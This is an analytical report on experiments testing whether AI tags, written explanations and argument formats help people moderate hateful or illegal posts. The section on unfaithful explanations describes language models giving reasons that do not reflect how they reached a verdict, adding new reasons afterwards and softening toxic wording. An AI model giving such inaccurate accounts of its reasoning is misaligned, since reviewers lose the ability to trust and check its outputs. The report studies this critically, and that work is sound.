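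Kath and colleagues suggest that pointing reviewers to the relevant policy clause saves them from having to match content to complex rules. For experienced moderators, that matching seems to take little time, or at least seeing the clause doesn't shorten it. New moderators, and experienced ones just after a policy change, might benefit more, but this experiment tested neither group.

In the survey, 84% of moderators preferred tags to the other two screens, and 60% said they used them consistently. They mainly complained that some tags were wrong and that they still had to read the whole post for context.

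Tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. Over a million reviews, that comes to about 372 hours out of 5,039, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 550 hours based on the standard error. The saving might matter to platforms because, in a simulation of Twitter moderation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the main constraint was the number of people available to review the posts that software flagged. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful posts in German. If the saving carried over, 1,000 moderators with tags could do the work of about 1,080. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German, so a gain of 8% would do very little to fill that shortage.

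### Did the moderators trust wrong tags?

Moderators could review faster by accepting whatever the tags implied. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, either overall or on the posts with wrong explanations. This is encouraging, but half of those posts can't reveal over-reliance because a moderator who trusted the wrong explanation would still reach the right decision. For example, a moderator who believed that the trans boyfriend was the target would still have correctly called the post a violation.

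The evidence therefore comes from the 80 harmless posts on each screen, where moderators who believed the tags would answer wrongly. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgements of these posts per screen. If about 80% were correct, accuracy would have to drop by roughly 2.5 percentage points for a comparison of the pooled judgements to reach significance, so a smaller drop could easily have been missed. In a million posts with the same mix, 100,000 would be harmless, and each percentage point drop in accuracy on those would mean 1,000 more judged to be violations.

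Overall accuracy is even less informative here, because a moderator who called every post a violation would have scored 90%, close to the 92.13% that the best moderator scored without explanations.

### How firm the time saving is

Of the nine moderators who saw the tags first, three were slower with tags, two were faster and four showed no significant change. Of the 16 who began with another screen, seven were faster with tags and none were slower.

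Practice probably explains much of this pattern. Almost half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work in topic, slang and abbreviations. The PLEAD posts were also unusually tricky because the people who wrote them had been trying to fool a classifier. Moderators would have needed time to adjust to the posts with or without tags, and those who started with tags adjusted while the tags were shown. The results for individual moderators therefore mix the effect of tags with the effect of practice.

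The average saving is less vulnerable to order effects, since each screen came first for eight or nine moderators. Tags came first for nine, which would slightly reduce the measured saving. But the standard error comes from a statistical model in which tags change everyone's time by the same amount. There were only 25 moderators, and tags may well help some more than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

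Some of the time saved might also come from the moderators' belief that they were getting help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster when they thought an AI system was assisting them, even though the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform badly. The cited rule is partial evidence against this explanation, because it also looked like help but saved no time. But moderators had a low opinion of the rule, so it may not have raised the same expectations. The Snapchat experiment didn't include random tags, which would have been a better control.

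### Tags from a real model

The biggest obstacle to using the Snapchat result is the quality of the tags. The experiment simulated a system whose explanations were right 80% of the time. The best model available then had an F1 of 52.96% on PLEAD. Calabrese and colleagues did not use it because frequent errors would have hidden the value of correct tags. That was a reasonable way to test whether good tags help, but it leaves open whether a platform could have produced tags good enough to save any time.

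The model in the 2022 paper had an F1 of 53% but got the entire set of tags right for only 13.88% of posts. People didn't match each other very well either. On the non-hateful posts, one crowdworker's tags had an F1 of 61.52% against the others' and matched them exactly 21.59% of the time. Many mismatches came from people choosing different but equally valid words as the insult, so an explanation that doesn't match exactly may still be useful.

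Models have improved since. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025), a model reached an F1 of 69.93% on PLEAD and got 25.67% of posts exactly right. The same type of model scored only 22.95% on a new test set that paired targets and abuse in unfamiliar ways. Adding synthetic posts to the training data raised this to 44.98%. One model in the paper labelled "should be shot" as a threat in a post about lesbians but missed the same words in a post about Indigenous Australians. Tags that fail this way would be least reliable when abuse targets a new group, which is also when moderators have the least experience to draw on.

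Newer language models still struggle with exact tagging. In *SPAR-Hate*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the target, the words that attack it and whether the attack is harmful. On English posts, GPT-5.4 scored 2.61 out of 100 when given only a few examples, and 15.81 in a system that collects proposals from several simulated perspectives and chooses between them. These scores come from a different dataset and give no credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with the 53%. The main remaining error was including too many surrounding words, which would hardly mislead a moderator. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the Snapchat study with a current model's own tags.

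### Real and random tags

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested tags from a model and random tags, which the Snapchat experiment lacked. Random tags act as a placebo because they look like an explanation but carry no information about the post. Earlier experiments with placebo explanations had mixed results. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues) found that empty explanations from a nutrition recommender could produce about as much trust as real ones, though with only 30 participants. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when the predictions came with bogus explanations than when they came with none.

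Carvallo and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers, whom they call moderators, through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. Each judged about 63 texts. Five senior moderators had chosen the texts from a collection that includes a lot of implicit hate speech, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four of the five agreed.

Intent tags marked words that expressed derogation, threats, incitement to hate crimes, negative comparisons or general hostility. Group tags marked mentions of a social group, including slurs. A smaller model learned to produce both kinds of tag by training on examples that GPT-4o had labelled.

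| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per text | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67% | 27.04 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.33 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.28 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.12 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.52 | 2.54 |
| Confidence score | 71% | 31.78 | 3.08 |
| Random confidence score | 67% | 33.67 | 3.12 |

The ratings measure how helpful people found the tags or, in the last two rows, how certain they thought the model was. People rated real tags much higher than random ones but rated real and random confidence scores almost the same.

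Accuracy with random intent tags was about the same as with no tags, so a placebo effect can't explain the 12-point gain from real ones. Group tags raised accuracy by only one point, perhaps because they show whom a text mentions, which most readers can already see. Intent tags add what the writer is doing to that group.

An intent tag such as "derogation" also suggests that the system considers the text hateful, so part of the gain may have come from people following the system's advice. The classifier in the experiment was right 70% of the time, and people who saw intent tags were right 79% of the time. The paper reports this nine-point difference as 12.9%, which is relative to the classifier's 70%. A stricter test would compare the participants with a simple rule that calls every text with an intent tag hateful. If that rule were also right 79% of the time, the participants would have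 added no accuracy beyond what the tags provided.

The extra time is also hard to interpret, because participants who saw tags or scores had to rate them, a step that those who saw only the text didn't have. Intent tags added 6.3 seconds compared with the text alone. A confidence score added 4.7 seconds, even though it takes almost no time to read. If most of that was spent on the rating, the tags themselves added perhaps a second or two.

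The rating step was the same for real and random tags, so comparing them avoids this problem. People took five seconds longer with random intent tags than with real ones, presumably because they tried to make sense of the random tags. An inaccurate tagger could therefore slow moderators down by more than the 1.34 seconds that good tags saved at Snapchat.

### Why moderators sped up and crowdworkers slowed down

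The rating step may explain most of the crowdworkers' delay. Experience and practice probably explain much of the remaining difference between the experiments. A Snapchat moderator already knows what a protected characteristic is, so with a tag they no longer have to search the post for one before applying the rule. A crowdworker who has just read the guidelines has to work out what the category means and whether the marked words fit it, so a tag gives them more to think about.

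The crowdworkers also had more to gain from thinking. They were right on 67% of texts without help, while even the least accurate Snapchat moderator scored 73.13%, though on different posts. A tag can give people who are unsure of the standard a reason they would have missed, but it mostly confirms what people who know the standard well were about to decide.

The moderators also had much more practice than the crowdworkers. They saw 800 posts with tags, enough to get used to the format and make up the time spent learning it, while the crowdworkers judged about 63 texts in total. Three of the moderators slowed down after starting with tags, which suggests that professionals need time to adjust too.

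These explanations are plausible, but the two experiments don't show which of them are correct. The experiments also differed in the texts, the type of tag and the tags' accuracy. Testing both groups on the same posts with the same tags would be more informative than another comparison across papers.

Crowdworkers and moderators can also apply different standards to the same comment. In *PerspectiveMod* (2025), Vecchi, Falk and colleagues asked five experts and a larger group of crowdworkers which comments in online discussions needed a moderator to step in. The experts chose fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers chose up to 90%. The task concerned the quality of discussion rather than hate speech, and the experts hardly agreed with one another about individual comments. Only the experts saw a display of what had influenced a model's prediction. Even so, a tag pointing out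 a possible fault could affect someone who rarely intervenes very differently from someone who almost always would.

Tags may be least useful on the posts that moderators find hardest. The Snapchat moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and a lack of cultural context make them unsure in their regular work. A tag can mark an unfamiliar word as derogatory, but it can't show what the word means or who uses it. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for complex posts, which they think could improve accuracy but not speed.

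## Free-text explanations of hateful posts

Some posts are hateful only by implication and contain no word that a highlight or tag could usefully mark. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone telling a woman to get "one of the boys" to carry something because it's too heavy for her. A written explanation can state the implication that women are weak.

Zhang and colleagues tested free-text explanations of hateful posts on 454 crowdworkers. Explanations written by experts made people clearly more accurate on difficult posts, while those from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, made no difference overall. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write arguments that a tweet was or wasn't hateful. Either kind of argument could change people's judgment of how hateful the tweet was.

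### Naming the implied stereotype

Zhang and colleagues' explanations name the group that a post targets and the stereotype it implies. For the remark about carrying, the group is women and the stereotype is that they are physically weak. Some harmless posts look toxic, often because they contain swearing. For these, the group is "N/A" and the explanation gives a reason to leave the post up, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

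Every participant labelled the same 30 posts: 10 easy, 10 subtly toxic, and 10 harmless but toxic-looking. A classifier had misjudged all 20 difficult posts, and two of the researchers considered them hard but not ambiguous. Participants chose from four labels: "allow" for inoffensive posts, "lenient" for aggressive or profane posts without prejudice, "moderate" for prejudiced posts, and "block" for hate speech.

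The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only the post, and another also saw whom the post targeted, according to GPT-3.5. The third saw a full explanation from GPT-3.5, and the fourth saw one from "experts", who were two of the researchers.

| What participants saw | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | Median seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
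| Post only | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 15.0 |
| Expert explanation | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and by 4.7 points overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 points on harmless posts that looked toxic. With about 113 people in each group and ten posts of each kind, the 2.4-point gain could easily be chance, but the 7.2-point gain probably isn't. Ten posts are very few, though, and another ten might give different results.

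GPT-3.5's full explanations were also no more useful overall than its one- or two-word names for the targeted group. Adding the stereotype to the group's name raised accuracy by 0.6 points on subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 3.8 points on harmless posts that looked toxic.

### Why the expert explanations helped

The expert explanations may have helped partly by revealing the answer. The screen showed no verdict, but an explanation that names a group and a stereotype implies that the post is toxic, and "N/A" implies that it isn't. In the expert condition, these implied verdicts were always right, so anyone who followed them every time would have scored 100% if the four labels were merged into "toxic" and "not toxic".

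Participants scored 80.4% on this two-label version, and only 64.1% on the subtly toxic posts. In more than a third of those cases, they judged the post acceptable even after seeing an explanation of the prejudice, so they were not just copying the implied verdict. But because no group saw the right verdict without the reasoning, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the verdict and how much from the reasoning.

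Participants also had an incentive to agree with the explanations. Zhang and colleagues warned in the instructions that they might reject the work of anyone whose labels consistently disagreed with other people's, so an unsure participant could reasonably have treated the explanation as a hint about the expected answer.

The same research team chose the posts, checked their labels and wrote the expert explanations, so the explanations conveyed the standard that the team used to mark the answers. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, a joke about Jesus's favourite gun being a nail gun counted as harmless, while a joke about people from Alabama counted as toxic. The more liberal participants also matched the labels more often than the conservative ones. However, moderators also have to apply somebody else's standard, so an explanation that conveys it could be useful.

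### What wrong explanations did

GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for all the easy posts and for nine of the ten harmless posts that looked toxic, but for only six of the ten subtly toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues think these mistakes are a key reason its explanations helped less than the experts'.

On one post that denied that a transgender woman was a woman, 39.7% of people answered correctly without help. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the prejudice, and 60.2% of people who saw its explanation answered correctly, slightly more than the 58.1% who did so with the expert explanation.

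Another post joked that Alabama is "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". Eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry is for tracing relatives, so the joke implies that people from Alabama marry within their families. GPT-3.5 gave the targeted group as "N/A" and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who saw this explanation, 39.8% answered correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation and 60.0% of those who saw the expert explanation. Zhang and colleagues picked this post to illustrate the problem, so a typical wrong explanation may reduce accuracy less.

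The explanation of the Alabama joke is probably harder to reject because it is mostly true. The post really is a joke about two websites. People who haven't understood the joke have little reason to suspect that the explanation misses the point, and even those who have may start to wonder whether the missed point matters.

On the two-label version, people were right about the ten subtly toxic posts 56.4% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the experts'. If GPT-3.5's six correct explanations worked as well as the experts', and the ten posts were equally difficult, we can roughly estimate that people were right only about 45% of the time on the four posts with wrong explanations. GPT-4, which came out while the researchers were finishing the work, was right on 80% of the subtly toxic posts. If people had responded to its explanations in the same way, their accuracy would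 have risen to about 60%.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor indicator of how much the explanations helped. Nearly equal shares agreed that GPT-3.5's explanations (77.1%) and the experts' (78.1%) made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

Both kinds of explanation added more than four seconds per post. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of this was thinking time, because showing only the targeted group added almost as much. That is plausible, but the extra thinking helped little when people saw only the group. More people found the task mentally demanding with only the group shown (56%) than with a full explanation (41%).

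With expert explanations, reviewers would take about 72 minutes longer to label 1,000 posts of this mix and would get 47 more right, or one for every minute and a half of extra work. With GPT-3.5's explanations, they would spend the extra time without getting any more right. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for hard posts, which would yield more correct labels for the extra time. But a live system would need some way to recognise those posts, and the researchers identified theirs by checking where a classifier had made mistakes.

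### Arguments for either verdict

Wang and colleagues used 100 tweets that three people had previously labelled as hateful or normal. They chose 25 tweets for each possible number of "hateful" votes, from zero to three, and used the majority vote as each tweet's label. They then asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, both in a short version and in a longer one that reasoned step by step. They also asked it for the tweet's context without suggesting a verdict.

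The 2,400 respondents, all living in the United States, rated how hateful a tweet was on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Each tweet got three ratings in each of eight conditions, which works out to one tweet per person.

| What GPT-3 wrote | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
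| Short argument that it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

People rated the non-hateful tweets 3.16 on average on a five-point scale without help. The short arguments raised that average to 3.64 or lowered it to 2.73, and both changes were statistically significant. The short argument that a tweet was hateful had no effect on ratings of tweets that were actually hateful, presumably because most people didn't need persuading.

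On average, people who saw a short argument for the wrong verdict rated non-hateful tweets (3.64) about the same as hateful ones (3.57). People who saw no explanation rated the hateful tweets 0.8 points higher than the non-hateful ones, and those who saw a short argument for the right verdict rated them 1.2 points higher.

When people saw both short arguments, the averages were almost the same as with no explanation. Wang and colleagues recommend showing both sides because it reduces the risk of misleading moderators. Designers could use the same format in tools that help users report illegal posts, the subject of *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). But reading both short arguments didn't noticeably help people distinguish hateful tweets from harmless ones.

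The step-by-step pair did slightly better, but it averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pair. Reading 173 words takes about 43 seconds at an ordinary speed, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on an entire post. On phones, some of these texts didn't fit on one screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. Wang and colleagues found fewer changed labels after excluding these 69. Reading both sides may have helped, but the people who scrolled to the end were probably more careful to begin with.

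### Did explanations mislead people on 20% of tweets?

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They labeled ratings of 1–2 as non-hateful and 4–5 as hateful, then took the majority label from the three raters. They counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label with an explanation differed from its majority label without one.

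The problem is that three different people rated the tweet each time, so some labels would have changed even if nobody had seen an explanation. If a share p of people would call a tweet hateful, the chance that most of a random trio will do so is

M = p²(3 − 2p)

and the chance that two separate trios reach different verdicts is 2M(1 − M). When four in five people agree about a tweet, two trios will still disagree about 19% of the time.

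Such disagreement was more likely because half of the chosen tweets had split the original three raters two to one. Suppose that two-thirds of people would agree about each of these contested tweets, and 95% about each of the others. Two unaided trios would then disagree on 38% of the contested tweets and 1% of the rest, or 20% overall. These agreement rates are guesses, but they show that ordinary disagreement could produce a figure as large as the paper's.

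One tweet told someone to "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three unaided raters gave it 2, 2 and 4, so it was labelled non-hateful. Three other people, who saw a short argument that it was hateful, gave it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the label to hateful. But they rated the argument's persuasiveness at only 2 out of 5 on average, so they may have disliked the tweet anyway.

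Many labels also changed when people saw both short arguments, even though the average ratings barely moved. Random disagreement could explain this, but so could arguments that raised ratings on some tweets and lowered them on others.

Opposite arguments moved the average ratings in opposite directions, so the explanations did influence people. But the 20% figure isn't a reliable measure of how often they changed a decision, because the study had no second unaided trio for each tweet to show how many changes to expect by chance. Wang and colleagues also compared the new labels with the unaided trio's labels rather than those in the original dataset, so some of the "misclassifications" may have been corrections.

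### When a persuasive explanation is evidence

GPT-3 wrote an argument for whichever verdict the researchers requested, so the existence of an argument was no evidence that the verdict was right. A persuasive argument is evidence for a verdict only if the model is more likely to produce one when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text this persuasive | verdict right) / P(text this persuasive | verdict wrong)

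Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's verdict has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads a persuasive explanation for it. If the model writes explanations this persuasive for 60% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If it writes them for 60% of right verdicts and 50% of wrong ones, the odds rise only to 4.8 to 1, or about 83%. If it writes them equally often for right and wrong verdicts, the reviewer's estimate should stay at 80%, however convincing the explanation feels.

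Wang and colleagues' respondents rated how persuasive they found each argument, from 1 to 5:

| GPT-3's argument | Persuasiveness when right | Persuasiveness when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, "hateful" | 3.60 | 3.37 | 0.23 |
| Short, "not hateful" | 3.03 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.38 | 3.27 | 0.11 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 3.21 | 2.79 | 0.42 |

Arguments that a tweet was hateful were nearly as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right, so a reviewer should learn very little from finding one convincing. A convincing argument that a tweet was not hateful is somewhat better evidence. On the non-hateful tweets, the short argument for the wrong verdict was rated more persuasive on average (3.37) than the one for the right verdict (3.03), so choosing the more convincing side would often have led to a mistake. Measuring the strength of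 this evidence would require the share of texts at each level of persuasiveness, not just average ratings, but differences this small suggest that it is weak.

Fluency is even less informative about whether a verdict is right. Respondents rated the short "hateful" arguments 3.85 for fluency when they were right and 3.91 when they were wrong. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations from Claude and Llama models of why a text might be hate speech. Explanations of wrong verdicts scored lower for content, though their fluency could still be acceptable. Content is therefore somewhat informative, at least for people who examine it closely enough to rate it.

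Deployed systems usually explain their own verdicts rather than argue for one that someone else has chosen. If the model is accurate, its verdict is evidence, but the reviewer has that evidence even without an explanation. A persuasive explanation adds little if the model is about as persuasive when it is wrong, a problem that also arises when models explain factual claims.

An explanation is more useful when it points out something the reviewer can check. Someone who reads that the Alabama joke is about people marrying relatives can reread the post and see that this fits. They don't need to know how often GPT-3.5 is right, because they now understand the joke themselves.

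### When the written reason isn't the real one

An explanation can be persuasive, and even correct, without being faithful to how the model reached its verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 generated a verdict, then the targeted group, then the explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. It may still describe what the model responded to, but the procedure doesn't ensure that. Zhang and colleagues also sampled the explanation with some randomness, so another run could have given a different reason for the same verdict.

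Wang and colleagues specified the verdict in GPT-3's instructions, so the arguments don't show which verdict GPT-3 would have given on its own. A model that writes its reasoning before its verdict avoids this problem, but its verdict may still depend on something missing from the reasoning.

Models can also leave reasons out or add them later. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters listed its reasons for calling a post toxic. When the researchers asked about its reliance on these reasons, its answer indicated that no others were needed. But when they asked what information from outside the post the verdict required, it produced new reasons, including victim blaming. This suggests that a written list of reasons may be incomplete or partly invented afterwards. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that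 an explanation was faithful, because a model could give the same false reason every time.

Some explanations are unfaithful because their wording is too polite. Kath and colleagues describe research by Meguellati in which language models often removed toxic wording from their explanations, even though the explanations needed it as evidence.

Whether this matters to a reviewer depends on what the explanation is for. The expert explanations that helped most in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were useful because they were right about the posts, even though they didn't describe any model's reasoning. A correct reason is enough for deciding on a single post. But if a classifier reacts to the word "gay" and a language model then writes a sensible-sounding paragraph about hostile tone, the paragraph hides a fault that showing the word match would have revealed.

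### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with the leading models of 2026. Today's models would probably write fewer wrong explanations than GPT-3.5, but the remaining wrong ones may be harder to spot, so people's accuracy might not improve in proportion.

Some recent research evaluates the explanations themselves rather than the decisions people make with them. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), annotators used a human-written explanation as a reference when rating how well a model explained why a meme was hateful or benign. Moderators have no such reference, so a high rating doesn't show that the explanation would help them reach the right decision.

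More recent models have influenced people's judgements in other tasks. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. Explanations from GPT-4 made them more confident and more likely to agree with one another, but also drew them towards GPT-4's answers when these differed from the reference labels.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to common-sense questions and collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible the answers were. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered theirs by more than a point. When people saw both sides, the effects didn't cancel out as fully as they had with the tweets. On questions about social situations, right answers scored about 1.8 points higher than wrong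 ones when people saw no arguments, but only 1.0 points higher when they saw both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the participants may explain some of this.

Newer moderation experiments have had more success by giving reviewers information instead of arguments for a verdict. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions that helped people judge chatbot conversations each named a pattern, such as "promotes violence", quoted a short excerpt and explained the pattern in one sentence. The benefit varied widely between participants, and some gained almost nothing. Features from another system, which hadn't learned to find what the existing labels missed, didn't help.

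In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write notes for non-Koreans on the cultural background of Korean comments. In an initial study, participants without this help had marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Koreans widely condemn these collaborators, who cooperated with Japanese imperial policies during the colonial era, but the participants didn't share that sentiment and reacted to the words "root out". The notes drew on web searches and deliberately gave no verdict. By comparison, the context GPT-3 wrote for the tweets in Wang and colleagues' study often just summarised them.

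With these notes, three people's average accuracy on 12 comments rose from 22% to 61%. The test was tiny, though, and the participants judged the same comments twice, first without the notes and then with them. They could also answer "I don't know", which would explain why they scored so far below the 50% expected from guessing at first. Some of the gain may have come from participants being more willing to choose an answer. GPT-4o's accuracy also improved with the notes, from 67% to 92%.

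## One recommended answer versus arguments for and against

Readers of the notes on Korean comments received information and made the judgment themselves. Evaluative AI extends this approach by presenting evidence for and against several options, usually without recommending one. Miller (2023) proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* because he believes people fixate on a recommendation and seldom examine the reasons given for it.

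*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* compared the two approaches with people reporting illegal posts. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right law 74% of the time if they saw arguments for and against several laws, and 46% of the time if they saw one recommended law with a reason. When the AI was right, participants who saw the recommendation were faster and perhaps slightly more accurate. Experiments on other tasks have found that showing arguments for and against has smaller benefits or none.

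### The case for leaving out the recommendation

Miller starts from how people make decisions. Someone faced with a puzzling symptom, for example, thinks of a few possible causes, looks for evidence on each, and settles on the one that fits best. A recommendation skips these steps and leaves the person to work out why the system chose its answer. If they prefer another answer, the explanation is little help because it only supports the recommended one.

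In Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A useful tool would therefore supply evidence against whatever option the person has in mind, even if the software would have picked the same one.

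In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then look at the other two diagnoses. Interfaces that require a first guess also make people think for themselves, but they usually show a recommendation afterwards.

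Miller intends this approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, when people have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale, and he doubts that his approach would reduce mental effort. A moderation queue is therefore close to the opposite of the setting he describes, but a user who reports an illegal post makes that kind of decision only occasionally.

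### Choosing a law for an illegal post

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a way to report illegal content. A report must include the content's web address, the reporter's identity, a statement of good faith, and a sufficiently detailed explanation of why the content is illegal.

Most people don't know the law well enough to do this easily. Facebook's form for Germany lists 22 legal provisions, plus "something else". The researchers modelled their form on it and recruited 450 people in Germany through an online platform, with 150 in each of three groups. Everyone saw the same list of provisions. The first group had no help. For the second, the form highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The third group could read arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

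Each participant went through a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Both illegal posts broke the same law, which banned either certain symbols, inciting crime, inciting hatred or selling drugs. In the two groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other, and the researchers varied which came first.

The planted errors were of three types. A post that calls foreigners "parasites" and says they should be driven out, for example, counts as incitement to hatred. A near-miss error would be to cite a closely related law, such as the one against inciting crime. An overly broad error would be to cite a more loosely related law, such as the one against defamation of religions, and an irrelevant error would be to cite an unrelated law, such as the one against forging data.

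In the two-sided format, the strongest arguments supported the same wrong provision. Participants in that group therefore also had to resist misleading help, though they could see arguments for other provisions.

### When the help was wrong

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
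| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The 28-point difference when the help was wrong is too large to be chance. The paper also reports that the two-sided format raised the odds of a right answer about elevenfold (odds ratio 10.96, 95% interval 4.35 to 27.65), but this figure applies only to near-miss errors. Across all errors, the odds rose from 0.85 to 2.85, a factor of 3.3.

The benefit of seeing both sides depended heavily on the type of error. The percentages here are rough estimates calculated from the paper's odds ratios and overall accuracy. On near-miss errors, about 23% of people with a single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with about 76% of those who saw both sides. On overly broad errors, the figures were about 44% and 78%. On irrelevant errors, both groups were right about 70–75% of the time. The paper describes an advantage for every type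 of error, but in its statistical models the advantage on irrelevant errors is close to zero.

This makes sense, because people don't need a list of arguments to see that an attack on foreigners has nothing to do with forging data. Incitement to crime is much harder to reject, since the post seems to call for something unlawful. A person with no legal training might only realise it is wrong after reading the case for incitement to hatred. If better models make fewer absurd mistakes, a larger share of their errors will be near-misses, where a single recommendation did the most damage.

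The boundaries between the types are rough, though. For posts selling drugs, the researchers classed forging data as a "near-miss" and incitement to hatred as "overly broad", although neither has much to do with selling opioids. About a fifth of the people who received help saw these posts.

The researchers also measured how far each chosen provision was from the right one, from 0 for the right provision to 3 for an irrelevant one. The two-sided format reduced this distance for near-miss errors (odds ratio 0.22, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.47), again with no apparent benefit on irrelevant errors. The researchers conclude that the format helped people avoid the worst mistakes even when they didn't find the right answer. But right answers count as a distance of 0, so a format that produces more of them reduces the distance even if the wrong answers are no closer. Comparing only the wrong answers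 would have been a better test.

The accuracy formula from the start of the report shows when the two-sided format is worth using. With a single recommendation, r is 0.867 and s is 0.46. With both sides, r is 0.82 and s is 0.74. If the AI is right 70% of the time, people would be right 74.5% of the time with a recommendation and 79.6% of the time with both sides. The two formats are equally accurate when the AI is right about 86% of the time, and above that the single recommendation is more accurate.

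That break-even point is uncertain, because the 4.7-point difference when the help was correct wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.19). If that difference was due to chance, the two-sided format would be more accurate with any model that makes mistakes. But a test of whether the two formats were equally accurate to within five points was also inconclusive.

The experiment shows which kind of help was better when the AI was wrong. The paper doesn't report how often people chose the right provision without help, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none.

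### The reasons people wrote

Participants also had to explain why each post was illegal. Two trained raters scored these explanations from 1 to 5 on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality and depth of reasoning, and overall quality. None of the scores differed reliably between the three groups. The largest gap was 0.17 points (p = 0.16), between the two-sided format and no help on depth of reasoning.

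People given a single recommendation scored slightly higher than people without help on all four measures, though the differences could easily be due to chance. These scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation can make people's explanations worse than having no help.

One likely reason for the similar scores is that the form made everyone mark the relevant legal elements and point to evidence in the post. This may have helped all three groups so much that the arguments made little further difference. The scores also didn't fall reliably when the AI was wrong, even though many more people chose the wrong law. A moderator therefore can't assume that a well-written report cites the right provision.

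Participants also chose what should happen to the post. After overly broad errors, 91.7% of people in the two-sided group and 81.5% in the recommendation group chose a severe action such as removal, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.15). The posts were illegal, so removing them may well have been right, though the paper calls this over-removal. After irrelevant errors, almost nobody routed the report as out of scope. The paper treats this as a failure, though it acknowledges that the measure or the form may be at fault. Most of these people had chosen the right provision, so it's unclear what they did wrong.

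### Eight posts and planted errors

Each participant saw only two illegal posts and one wrong suggestion. The 300 people in the two groups with help judged illegal posts drawn from the same set of eight, two for each law. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people handled these posts, but weaker evidence about how they would handle illegal posts in general.

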